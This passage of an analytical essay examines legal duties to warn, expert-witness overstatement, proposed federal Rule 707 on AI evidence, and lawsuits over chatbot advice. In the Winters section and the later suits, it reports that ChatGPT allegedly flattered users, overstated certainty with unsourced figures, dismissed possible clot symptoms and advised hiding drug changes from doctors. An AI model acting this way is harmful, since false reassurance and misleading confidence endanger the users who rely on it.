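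Most of the legal argument so far has been about where to hold the trials. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the September suits came about because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI then filed dozens of motions asking the federal court in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province itself sued in California on September 21, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

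On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) says she ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The order did not address whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning. OpenAI has disputed such a duty in a separate case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

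### Would Tarasoff apply to OpenAI?

If the plaintiffs can prove their account of the internal review, their case resembles *Tarasoff* on the point that mattered most to the court: trained people looked at the evidence and judged that the danger was real. OpenAI would then have the same trouble Poddar's therapists had in arguing that nobody can predict violence. Lior calls the case relatively straightforward for this reason.

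The Van Rootselaar case differs from *Tarasoff* in two ways. OpenAI was not Van Rootselaar's therapist, and courts normally require someone to protect a person from another's crimes only if they have a special relationship with the offender or the victim. Public accounts of the flagged conversations also do not mention a named target, and "real people" might be too vague to count as reasonably identifiable victims under California's statute for therapists. That statute does not bind OpenAI, but a judge creating a duty for AI companies would probably look to it for limits.

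Canadian law may be more flexible about the victim and the timing. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist reveal that a man accused of assault planned to kidnap and kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver, even though the information came under lawyer-client privilege. The court required a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group, but said a clear threat could be imminent even if the speaker meant to carry it out three years later. The decision only permitted disclosure, but it suggests that OpenAI's test of immediate risk may be too narrow if it covers only danger in the next few days.

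Causation could also be difficult to prove, because the plaintiffs have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. In *Tarasoff*, the therapists did call the police, who spoke to Poddar and released him.

The strongest argument against a broad duty is the number of people who use these systems. Justice Tobriner considered unnecessary warnings a "reasonable price" in the case of a therapist, who might have a few dozen patients. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Reporting everyone it flagged to the police would expose thousands of novelists, angry teenagers and frightened patients to investigation, and the police could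 miss the 90 real cases among them.

Human review can reduce the number of false reports. If reviewers cleared all but 200 of the flagged accounts, and those 200 included 80 of the 90 real threats, 40% of their reports would be correct. A duty that begins when a trained reviewer finds a credible threat would therefore be much easier to justify than a duty to report every automated flag. Lior favors a narrow duty like this and warns that a broad one could encourage companies to stop monitoring so that they never learn of a threat. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, but a rule based only on what reviewers actually concluded would reward it. Drug makers cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant because the FDA requires them to collect and analyze reports of side effects.

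### Two thresholds for speaking

| Who must decide | What triggers a warning | Who receives it | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | Reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard | Usually the doctor | Patients avoid a useful drug, and doctors pay less attention to other warnings |
| California therapist | A serious threat against an identifiable victim | The victim and the police | A patient loses confidentiality and may face the police |
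| OpenAI, under its stated policy | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police | A harmless user comes under investigation |

The drug maker has to warn on weaker evidence, mostly because of the consequences of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm if it is, *r* the share of that harm a warning would prevent, and *C* the cost of giving the warning. A warning is worth giving when *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *H*). Courts do not calculate this, but English judges weigh much the same factors when they decide how many precautions a defendant should have taken.

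A dangerous drug and a violent patient can both kill, so *H* is large for both. A false warning on a label does little harm to each reader, but a false report to the police can do one person serious harm, and a report prevents nothing if the police do not act on it. The formula also helps explain why over-warning is dangerous. Every unnecessary warning makes readers less attentive, which lowers *r* for the warnings that matter.

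An AI adviser should therefore need much less evidence to warn a user about a danger to that user than a company should need to report the user to the police. For the patient taking verapamil, a 5% chance of a dangerous interaction would be ample reason to say, "These two drugs may interact and lower your blood pressure dangerously. Check with a pharmacist before you take them together." If the chatbot is wrong, the patient has made an unnecessary phone call.

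## FBI hair comparison and the limits on what an expert may claim

Drug makers and therapists have to speak before anyone knows whether harm will follow, whereas an expert witness testifies afterwards, when a court must decide what happened. American courts limit how certain the expert may sound. One of the main reasons for tightening those limits was that FBI laboratory examiners had for decades overstated to juries what they could tell from looking at hairs under a microscope.

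### What the examiners told juries

Until DNA testing of hair became routine at the FBI around 2000, examiners compared a hair from the crime scene with one from the suspect under a microscope, looking at features such as color and pigment. If the hairs looked alike, the examiner could properly say that the suspect might be the source. But nobody had good data on how often hairs from two different people look alike, so the examiner had no basis for saying how likely it was that the hair came from the suspect.

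In 1980 a Washington jury convicted Santae Tribble of murdering a taxi driver. An FBI examiner had testified that a hair from a stocking mask matched Tribble's in all microscopic characteristics, and the prosecutor suggested there was one chance in ten million that it was someone else's. Tribble had spent 28 years in prison by 2012, when DNA tests showed that none of the hairs from the stocking was his and that one came from a dog.

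After Tribble's case and two similar ones, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. They identified nearly 3,000 cases in which FBI examiners might have reported or testified on hair comparisons before 2000. Reviewers read the trial transcript or, if the defendant had pleaded guilty, the laboratory report. They looked for three kinds of overstatement, shown here with invented examples and the rules the Justice Department later adopted for its own experts.

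| Overstatement | Example | Later Justice Department rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tying the hair to one person | "This hair came from the defendant." | Do not claim to have excluded every other source |
| Giving odds without data | "The chance of a coincidence is one in 5,000." | Give no statistic without relevant and appropriate data |
| Treating experience as proof | "In 10,000 comparisons I have hardly ever confused two people." | Do not cite the number of past examinations as a measure of accuracy |

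The FBI announced the first results in April 2015, with about 500 cases reviewed. In 268 of them an examiner had testified against the defendant at trial, and in 257 of those (96%) the testimony contained at least one overstatement. Of the 28 examiners involved, 26 had overstated their findings in testimony or in a report. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, 33 of them after flawed testimony. By then, states had executed nine of the condemned defendants.

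Reviewers checked what examiners said, not whether the hairs came from the defendants, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the matches were wrong. *Correlation of Microscopic and Mitochondrial DNA Hair Comparisons*, by Max Houck and Bruce Budowle (2002), is a better guide to how often matches were wrong. It used mitochondrial DNA to check hairs from FBI cases. Examiners had associated 80 of the hairs with a particular person, and DNA showed that nine of those belonged to someone else. The false discovery rate was at least 11%, and may have been higher because people share mitochondrial DNA with their mother's relatives and sometimes with strangers.

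Even with an 11% error rate, hair comparison would be useful evidence if the police had other reasons to suspect the defendant. An expert could testify that the hairs look alike but that about one in nine such matches turns out to be wrong, which is a far higher chance of error than one in ten million.

The FBI's written reports commonly stated that hair comparison is not a basis for absolute personal identification. This disclaimer was true, but it appeared whether the match was strong or weak, and it did not stop examiners from implying an identification on the witness stand. Like the tax lawyers' email warning, it did not control the confidence of the particular statement it accompanied.

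### From general acceptance to error rates

Trial judges were supposed to keep unreliable expert evidence away from juries. For most of the twentieth century, many applied the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which required a technique to have gained general acceptance in its field. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to show that he had passed an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. The court excluded the result because the technique had not gained that acceptance. Some states still use the *Frye* test.

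The *Frye* test of general acceptance works badly when the people in a field make their living from the technique. Hair examiners, for example, generally accepted hair comparison. The test also doesn't cover how confidently an expert may testify, since a field can accept a method without agreeing on how strong a conclusion it supports.

*Daubert* replaced *Frye* in the federal courts in 1993. Besides testing and error rates, a judge may consider peer review, standards for using the method, and its acceptance in the field. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to assess reliability to experts who rely on experience and technical skill. Houck and Budowle later published the sort of figure a judge could consider under the error-rate factor. But *Daubert* set no maximum error rate, and a judge can admit a method whose error rate is unknown if the other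 factors favor it.

Courts rarely used the new test against hair evidence. One exception came in 1995, when Frank Seay, a federal judge in Oklahoma, reviewed the conviction of Ron Williamson, who had come within five days of execution. Seay found hair comparison too unreliable to admit under *Daubert*. An appeals court agreed that Williamson should have a new trial, but for other reasons, and held that *Daubert* was the wrong test for reviewing a state conviction. DNA tests cleared Williamson in 1999.

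The drafters amended Rule 702 in 2023 partly because, as Furman explains, many courts had treated the rule's requirements as questions about how much weight the jury should give expert testimony, when they were conditions for admitting it at all. Under the amended text, a judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony meets each requirement before admitting it. According to the official note on the amendment, forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty if their method is subjective and so could be mistaken.

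Under that note, a judge can admit an expert's opinion but require the expert to state it less strongly. Judge Jed Rakoff had done this in *United States v. Glynn* (2008), a murder case in New York. A firearms examiner wanted to testify to "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" that bullets and casings came from particular guns. Rakoff thought the method was too subjective for that claim and let the examiner say only that a match was "more likely than not".

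### A phrase that meant 51% or nearly 100%

Lawyers had been asking experts for decades to recite phrases like the one Rakoff rejected. A pathologist or a handwriting examiner would give an opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", and some judges refused to hear an opinion without those words.

The National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, recommended in 2016 that experts stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty". Scientists do not use it in their own work, and the commission found no agreed definition. A juror who hears "scientific certainty" may take it to mean a probability close to 100%. In civil cases, though, many courts take "reasonable medical certainty" to mean only that something is more likely than not, which a 51% chance would satisfy. On the tax lawyers' scale, the same words could mean anything from "more likely than not"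 to well above "will".

Attorney General Loretta Lynch accepted the recommendation later that year for the Justice Department's own laboratories and prosecutors, except where a judge or the law requires the phrase. Starting in 2018, the department issued rules on examiners' language for one forensic discipline after another. In addition to the limits in the table above, these rules bar examiners from saying that their method is infallible or has a zero error rate.

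The rules forbid particular exaggerations but have two weaknesses. They apply to the department's own experts and not to most state and local laboratories, although the FBI had trained hundreds of state and local hair examiners. They also do not require examiners to volunteer a real error rate. A fingerprint examiner can comply by reporting a "source identification" without claiming to be infallible, which leaves the jury to guess whether the method fails once in 20 comparisons or once in 20,000.

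In a 2016 report on forensic methods, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had gone further, asking that juries hear measured error rates. These rates can vary widely between studies. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the council calculated that false matches in fingerprint comparison might occur as often as once in 306 cases based on one study and once in 18 based on another.

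### When "possible" is not enough

Civil courts also penalize too much hedging. An expert who says only that the defendant's conduct "possibly" caused the injury has not shown that this is more likely than not, so the judge may exclude the testimony or throw out the claim.

The *Daubert* case itself ended this way. The claimants were two children with birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court, where Judge Alex Kozinski ruled against them in 1995. Their epidemiologists were willing to say that Bendectin could have caused the defects, but none claimed that it more than doubled the risk.

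The doubling requirement comes from arithmetic. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 babies have a defect without the drug and 15 in 10,000 have it with the drug. The drug accounts for five of the 15, so a child picked from the 15 has a 5 in 15 chance, or 33%, of having been harmed by it. If *RR* is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, that chance is (*RR* − 1) / *RR*, which passes 50% only when *RR* is greater than 2.

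The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed that this formula can understate the chance that the drug caused the illness. A drug might bring on an illness earlier in people who would have developed it anyway, and those people would not show up as extra cases. An expert may also know something about the individual that rules out other causes. The doubling test is a reasonable starting point when population studies are the only evidence, but it works poorly as a fixed rule.

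The 33% drug also shows why an adviser needs to know what the advice is for. If the evidence behind the figure were sound, it would justify a warning on the label, since a drug that causes five extra birth defects per 10,000 babies is dangerous. Telling a pregnant woman about that risk would help her choose a treatment. But her child would lose a lawsuit based on the same evidence, because showing that the drug may have caused the defect isn't enough to prove that the manufacturer owes the child money.

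English courts apply the threshold strictly too. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a hip injury that a 13-year-old boy had suffered in a fall, and he was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge found that prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding it and awarded him £11,500, a quarter of the full damages. The House of Lords overturned the award because there was a 75% chance that the fall alone had made the disability inevitable, so the delay had not caused it on the balance of probabilities.

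A rule like this puts pressure on experts. A doctor who thinks the chance was 45% knows that the patient will get nothing, while an estimate of 55% may win the patient full compensation. Lawyers choose their own experts, so they can look for one who will give the higher figure, as some of Wood's tax clients looked for a more confident opinion.

Some American states reduce the pressure by letting patients recover damages for a lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award over a doctor's failure to diagnose stomach cancer. The jury put full damages for the death at $875,000 and found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the negligence, so it awarded 37.5% of the damages, $328,125. Under this approach, an expert's percentage affects the amount, and moving from 45% to 55% no longer changes the award from nothing to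 full damages. The court confined the doctrine to medical malpractice, where reliable survival statistics are often available.

A court can reject a weak opinion even when the expert uses the approved words. In *Schaefer v. Texas Employers' Insurance Association* (1980), a plumber with a rare form of tuberculosis blamed bird droppings in the soil where he worked. His doctor testified that this was the cause in "reasonable medical probability". The Texas Supreme Court found that the doctor was assuming both the strain of the disease and its presence in the soil, and treated the opinion as only a possibility. If an AI adviser replaced "possibly" with "probably" to sound more useful, its opinion should also be treated as only a possibility.

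Whether an expert may testify that something is only "possible" depends on who has to prove the point. In *Wilder v. Eberhart* (1992), a surgeon's experts wanted to testify about other possible causes of a patient's injury. The trial judge excluded this testimony because the experts could not say that any one of those causes was probable. A federal appeals court reversed because the surgeon did not have to prove what caused the injury and could defend the case by casting doubt on the patient's explanation.

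### Whether jurors notice the hedge

Restrictions on wording help defendants only if jurors respond to the difference. Experiments suggest that they often do not.

In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (2013), Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell gave people a short account of a crime and varied how an examiner described a fingerprint match. Some read a simple statement that the prints matched, and others read a longer one claiming near certainty. The wording made little difference to how likely readers thought the suspect was to be guilty. But when the examiner admitted that a mistake was possible, they gave the match less weight, whether the examiner was answering the prosecution or the defense.

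Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and William Crozier (2020) found much the same for firearm evidence in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*. They compared the traditional claim of a match with the cautious versions that judges and the Justice Department now prefer. Most of the cautious versions produced about as many guilty verdicts as the traditional one. Only the weakest, a statement that the examiner could not exclude the defendant's gun, clearly reduced guilty verdicts. Rakoff's compromise in *Glynn* may therefore have protected the defendant less than the judge hoped.

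One explanation is that people arrive with firm beliefs about forensic science. Most of Garrett and Mitchell's participants already thought that fingerprints are unique and that examiners identify them reliably. A juror who thinks a match is practically conclusive may hear "more likely than not" as professional modesty.

Information about performance seems to have more effect than an adjective. In a later study, Mitchell and Garrett (2019) told people how well the examiner had done on a proficiency test, and people gave the match less weight when the score was poor. Whether the examiner's errors were false matches or missed ones made no difference, although a false match is the error that can convict an innocent person. The mock jurors who read about a missed brain bleed also responded to an AI's error rate.

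Even a statistic can be more or less persuasive depending on its wording. Jonathan Koehler (2001), in *When Are People Persuaded by DNA Match Statistics?*, described the same coincidence in two ways. Some people read that the suspect had a 0.1% chance of matching if he was not the source. Others read that one in 1,000 people in the city who were not the source would also match. The first version was more persuasive. The second makes it easy to picture the other people who would match, about 1,000 of them in a city of a million.

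Weak evidence can push jurors in the wrong direction. Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments in which about 900 people read about a theft and an expert's evidence of varying strength. When the expert said that the evidence gave weak support to the prosecution, many participants became less inclined to think the accused guilty. They seem to have expected more from an expert and treated a small point against the accused as a point in favor. This happened mostly when the expert used words rather than numbers. People also changed their views much less than probability theory requires, even when the evidence was strong.

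These participants all read summaries and decided alone, so the effects may differ in size in real juries. The results are still evidence against relying on different wording. An expert who wants listeners to allow for error should say that the method makes mistakes and, if anyone has measured it, how often.

### A rule for evidence from machines

In May 2025 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules voted eight to one to seek public comment on proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's tests to machine output that a party offers without an expert. A typical example is a facial recognition result presented by a witness who, in Furman's words, merely "pressed the button". The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and drew 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

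The most common complaint was that the rule covered too much. It applied to "machine-generated evidence", except the output of "simple scientific instruments", and defined neither term. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free markets and limited government, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, also thought the rule too broad.

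A federal defender, Nicole Owens, suggested a better dividing line at the committee's May 2026 meeting. Software that only copies the contents of a phone may not need an expert. But if someone then feeds those contents into an AI tool that infers who knows whom, the tool is doing an analyst's work and should have to meet the same test as an analyst.

A second objection, from the Washington Legal Foundation, was that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, because setting out how to admit AI output without an expert could look like an invitation to do so. This is a serious worry, since the other side can cross-examine an expert about doubts and failures but not a program. The drafters responded by requiring an expert in nearly every case. Uslaner and Goldstein (2026), in *Proposed AI evidence rule highlights new challenges for federal practitioners*, had already thought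 that the published version would be hard to satisfy without one, particularly for a party that could not show sound data, an acceptable error rate and an explainable process.

Others thought the rule premature. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reported skepticism among the lawyers at a January hearing, where five witnesses testified. According to one submission in the hearing papers from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the situation the rule addressed was improbable because a party would be taking a risk by offering such technical evidence without an expert. The Justice Department said it would prefer no rule and that judges can already insist on an expert. Owens replied that defenders were already seeing this evidence in their cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed with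 her that the problem already existed.

The defenders have the stronger argument. A prosecutor's office can afford to run an AI tool in hundreds of cases, and most defendants plead guilty, so the tool's output could influence many convictions without leading to the published rulings that would prove the problem exists.

The committee redrafted the rule in response:

| | Published in August 2025 | Revised in May 2026 |
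|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Machine-generated evidence | The product of artificial intelligence |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Whether an expert must vouch for the system | Not stated | Ordinarily yes; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Advance notice to the other side | Not in the text | Required |

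Some commenters wanted standards for AI that were separate from Rule 702. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, advised against this because the same output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

The committee liked the revised version but did not publish it. Members agreed unanimously to discuss it with AI specialists and practicing lawyers at a mini-conference during their autumn meeting. They would also discuss a separate draft rule on deepfakes, which concerns whether a recording is genuine rather than whether an analysis is reliable. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* says the October event was to consider whether either rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"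 the project. Even if they revive it, rulemaking is slow. The committee estimated in May that a deepfake rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028.

### What Rule 707 would have required about errors

The text of the draft requires "reliable principles and methods" but never mentions an error rate. Under the explanatory note, a party might not need an expert if it has convincing validation tests and objective studies showing "a low rate of error". If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, but the party can overcome this with an expert who describes the system's training and shows that it rarely makes mistakes.

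An average error rate can hide poor performance in particular conditions, so the note also tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand. Suppose a facial recognition tool is wrong in 2% of its matches overall but in 30% of those from dark, blurred footage. If the case relies on such footage, a judge following the note should ask for the second figure. The note suggests checking whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, which matters because a developer can choose flattering test conditions.

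The note does not specify how low a "low rate" must be, or whether it covers false matches, missed matches or both. It also does not call for the system to report its confidence in the disputed result. A tool could print "match" for one face at 99% confidence and for another at 60%, and the party offering the printout would not have to disclose the difference.

The jury might not hear an error rate either. The judge decides before trial whether the tool is reliable, and the other side would have to bring up its failures. The note proposes only that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence is "subject to error" and is not reliable just because a machine produced it. In Garrett and Mitchell's experiment, an admission of possible error made people more careful. But the instruction would be the same for a tool that is wrong once in 10,000 matches as for one that is wrong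 once in ten.

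## Lawsuits over confident chatbot advice

A judge can stop an expert witness from overstating a conclusion before the jury hears it, but nobody checks a chatbot's answer before the user acts on it. Courts get involved only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over advice that he says nearly killed him. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* cites a report that this was the first known lawsuit seeking to hold the maker of a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice.

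### What GPT-4o allegedly told Winters

The details come from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). His lawyers chose which messages to quote, and no court has tested their account.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. He had bowel and prostate problems and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. In early June 2025 he had two dizzy spells, the second while preaching. Emergency workers then examined him and said he seemed stable. He took leave from his church and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner.

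Tech Justice Law alleges that during those weeks GPT-4o diagnosed Winters with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his approach "physiologically sound". It also allegedly told him that his condition would not count as serious until he had eight to ten more episodes.

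On July 13 Winters suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. Hours earlier he had asked GPT-4o about tenderness in his groin. It allegedly answered that the tenderness was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his existing complaints and "not something dangerous". His doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused the clots, and they doubted that he had dysautonomia at all.

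Long immobility can cause clots in the leg veins, which may break loose and travel to the lungs. Tenderness in the groin can be a sign of such a clot. "Very likely" minor may have been a fair estimate, since most such aches are harmless. The worse fault was the phrase "not something dangerous", which ruled out the chance that the ache was serious. Under the *Montgomery* test, a clot would be a material risk for someone who had hardly left his chair in five weeks, and the complaint describes no message warning him of one.

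The numbers may have made the advice more persuasive. A patient who reads "90%" or "8–10 more episodes" could reasonably assume the figure comes from a clinic's protocol. If GPT-4o had no source for these figures, they gave the false impression that it had researched them.

### Advice to see a doctor, early and late

Winters's lawyers say that GPT-4o cautioned him less as he used it more. In October 2024 he asked why part of his thigh went numb. GPT-4o listed possible causes, explained when to seek help and said it was important to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked about a prostate test result, and GPT-4o interpreted it without advising him to see a doctor. By March it was allegedly telling him what doses of supplements to take in the morning, at midday and in the evening.

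The complaint graphs how often GPT-4o referred Winters to a professional and concludes that such referrals "disappeared", but its own examples show that a few continued. In June 2025 GPT-4o mentioned discussing Parkinson's disease with a neurologist, and it wrote that certain drugs might help "with a skilled provider". In both cases, though, it then offered its own analysis or suggested that he could probably manage without the treatment.

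The timing of the change is consistent with causes other than longer conversations. OpenAI altered GPT-4o several times in early 2025 and expanded ChatGPT's memory of past conversations that April. It later admitted that one update had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". Winters's questions had also become more personal. OpenAI gave the lawyers' explanation some independent support in August 2025, when it wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions, though it was discussing users in mental distress. To separate the causes, an expert would need to ask the same version of GPT-4o the same medical questions with and without the long history.

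According to the complaint, ChatGPT displayed the same small, general disclaimer throughout this period: "can make mistakes. Check important info." Meanwhile, the cautions attached to particular answers became rarer as his symptoms got worse.

Winters also allegedly asked GPT-4o repeatedly, including in the days before the embolism, whether it was certain he did not need professional help. This may be the most important allegation for a claim about overconfidence. Even under *Sidaway*, the more lenient rule that *Montgomery* replaced, a doctor had to answer a patient's direct question truthfully. A truthful answer would have been that GPT-4o could not examine him and could not be certain.

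### Eight legal claims

Winters sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. He makes eight claims, which overlap.

| Claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|
| Defective design, in strict liability and in negligence | Flattery, human-like warmth and memory led users to trust bad medical advice |
| Failure to warn, in strict liability and in negligence | OpenAI knew of the danger, and its label was too weak |
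| Negligence based on licensing laws | ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair and deceptive |
| Negligent undertaking, against Altman | Altman took over safety testing before the launch and cut it short |
| Invasion of privacy | ChatGPT interfered with Winters's ability to make his own decisions |

The list does not include negligent misstatement, the tort that seems to fit bad advice most closely. Winters suffered a physical injury, so he can use product liability law instead, if ChatGPT counts as a product and the way it answered counts as a defect.

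A ruling in a related case helps Winters on the first point. A mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over her son's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. OpenAI could argue that "not something dangerous" is an expression. Winters could reply that his complaint is about a system designed to reassure people, which produced that sentence.

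Winters uses the licensing claim to try to avoid the question of what a reasonable chatbot maker would do. In California, a defendant who breaks a safety law is presumed negligent if the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. Winters says OpenAI broke the ban on practicing medicine without a license. His lawyers also rely on AB 489, California's law against AI systems that imply they hold a health care license, but that law took effect more than five months after his embolism.

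The New York case *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) shows a weakness in this approach. A patient became paralyzed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. The state's highest court held that the missing license did not prove negligence, because poor treatment caused the injury and a license would not have changed the treatment. New York's legislature later reversed that rule for unlicensed medical practice. Neither the decision nor the statute binds California courts, but OpenAI could similarly argue that liability should depend on the quality of the advice.

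### Would a warning have changed anything?

Winters has to prove that the advice was a substantial factor in his injury, and his complaint contains evidence both for and against that. He was already too dizzy to walk far, so he might have stayed in the recliner anyway. His doctors also thought that small, earlier clots might have caused some of the symptoms he had at home. If so, GPT-4o's advice to rest did not cause the first clots, but a doctor who examined him in June might have found them before the large one formed.

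It is also uncertain whether he would have gone to a doctor. His wife is a registered nurse, and members of his church had urged him to get help. OpenAI can argue that someone who ignored them would also have ignored a warning on a screen. But he kept asking GPT-4o whether it was sure, which suggests that its answer mattered more to him than their advice.

A jury can divide the fault between OpenAI and Winters. California reduces a claimant's damages by their share of the fault, in product liability cases as well as negligence. If jurors valued Winters's losses at $2 million and held him 40% responsible, he would receive $1.2 million.

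He also wants the court to order changes to ChatGPT, including ending a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help, refusing all requests for diagnosis or treatment, and suspending OpenAI's health products until independent auditors find them safe. The first change would address what allegedly happened to him. The second goes much further, because it would also stop ChatGPT from telling someone with groin pain that it might be a clot.

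OpenAI has responded publicly that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, diagnosis or treatment. According to The Next Web, the company added that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. But it also invites users to upload their medical records to ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026. That invitation makes it harder to argue that relying on ChatGPT for health advice is a misuse of the product.

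### Other suits, and no ruling yet on the advice

Several other claimants allege that ChatGPT gave them or a relative dangerous advice about drugs. Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the death of their son, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. They allege that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, with the herbal supplement kratom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports OpenAI's reply that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

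Two suits from October 2026 also concern medication. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, says that before he was hospitalized with mental health problems, ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*).

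In the main case about legal advice, the user's opponent, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026. The user had settled a disability claim against Nippon and later doubted her lawyer's advice that the settlement was final. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged those doubts, and that she dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to draft many meritless filings. It wants OpenAI to pay the cost of answering them. A professional who gives a client overconfident advice does not normally owe a duty to the client's opponent, so Nippon relies on other theories, such as interference with its settlement contract and practicing law without a license.

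Eight state attorneys general took a different approach on October 14, when they sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also dispute OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable", with examples that include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Because these suits concern how OpenAI described the whole system, the states can use the system's overall record without having to show why one patient believed one answer.

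Courts have so far ruled mainly on where and when to hear the cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law expects its latest suits to join that group. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April a federal judge refused to pause a related case over a suicide while the state cases proceeded. Neither ruling decides whether OpenAI is liable for confident bad advice.

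### Sixty patients in 16 versions

Even if Winters proves his whole case, it would show only what happened to one user. In *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health more systematically. They used 60 clinician-written patient scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario appeared in 16 versions, with changes to details such as the patient's race or sex and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. The researchers compared the resulting 960 answers about how urgently the patient needed care with doctors' judgments.

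ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) or signs of respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, usually toward less urgent care, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

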